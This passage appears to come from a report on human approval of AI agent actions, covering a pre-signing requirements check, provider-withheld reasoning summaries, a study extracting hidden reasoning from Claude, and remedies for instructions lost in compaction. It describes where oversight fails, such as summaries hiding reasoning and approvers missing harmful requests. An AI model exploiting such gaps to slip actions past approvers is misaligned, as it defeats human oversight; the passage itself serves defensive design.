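An extra check before signing blocked all these violations, mainly by flagging words in the request, such as "must", that no manifest item covered. It also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of harmless requests for the three models, although many of those would have failed or led to a violation anyway. The researchers call the result a best case because they took some of the check's word lists from the attacks themselves. In high-stakes cases, they recommend showing the user the extracted requirements before signing, but they did not test this.

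### Summaries of the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. An approver might want to read it to find out why the agent proposed an action, but the large providers usually show at most a summary.

Anthropic's *Thinking* states that users never receive Claude's raw reasoning through its API. A different model summarises the reasoning, and recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 return an empty field unless the developer requests the summary. An empty field therefore means that the service withheld the reasoning, not that there was none. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries that developers can request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written about the older models o3 and o4-mini, says that users see only summaries of the reasoning.

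Anthropic's stated reason is to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers, who can read these models' raw reasoning, not to show it to end users because it might contain harmful content or reveal confidential instructions. These concerns are reasonable for the general public but apply less well to a company's own auditor, who may need the full text to investigate a harmful action.

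There is little evidence on what the summaries leave out. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from Claude and found it about five times as long as the displayed summaries. The difference in length doesn't show how much was lost, since a summary is supposed to be shorter. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but one of them covered only the end of the reasoning, about how to format the answer, and contained none of the mathematics, which a reader would have had no way to tell. The raw reasoning may also be incomplete, because a model need not write down everything that influences its answer.

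### Comparing the remedies

Designers can link each line of a summary to its source, copy certain fields verbatim, or give people the full record.

| Remedy | File built from raw rows | Instruction lost in compaction | Requirement lost or changed in a handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Show which steps produced the file | No help, since a missing line has no link | Show where a quotation came from, but not what is missing |
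| Verbatim fields | Keep the restriction in view, but don't show what the file contains | Restore the instruction, if the software recognised it | Work if extraction was correct and nobody can alter the copy |
| Full record | Contains the evidence, but the approver has to connect it | Lets the user find the instruction, but the model no longer reads it | Lets someone compare the decision with the original request |

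Links are good for catching false statements but poor for catching omissions. They also depend on a recorder that the agent can't influence, since a link to the agent's own notes would prove little.

Verbatim fields are the most direct protection against omissions, but they only cover what someone thought to include. A payment has a few obvious fields, such as the amount and payee. A restriction like "summary totals only" can appear anywhere in a conversation, so software has to find it first and may miss it. Copying user messages in full avoids this problem. The copies take up more space, but the increase is manageable when most of the history consists of tool results.

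The full record leaves nothing out but takes the most work to review. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people with the chronological log took more than twice as long as those with the conventional prompt and still approved about a third of the harmful requests. The full record is therefore better suited to investigations and occasional checks of important actions than to every approval. Users can't get a full record of raw reasoning or of OpenAI's compacted contexts.

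The ledger combines all three remedies, and people who used it still approved 24.2% of the harmful requests. Where software can test whether an action breaks a restriction, it makes sense to block the action rather than rely on the approver to notice. When the provider's summary is unreadable, an application can also protect instructions by keeping its own list of them and resending it after each compaction.
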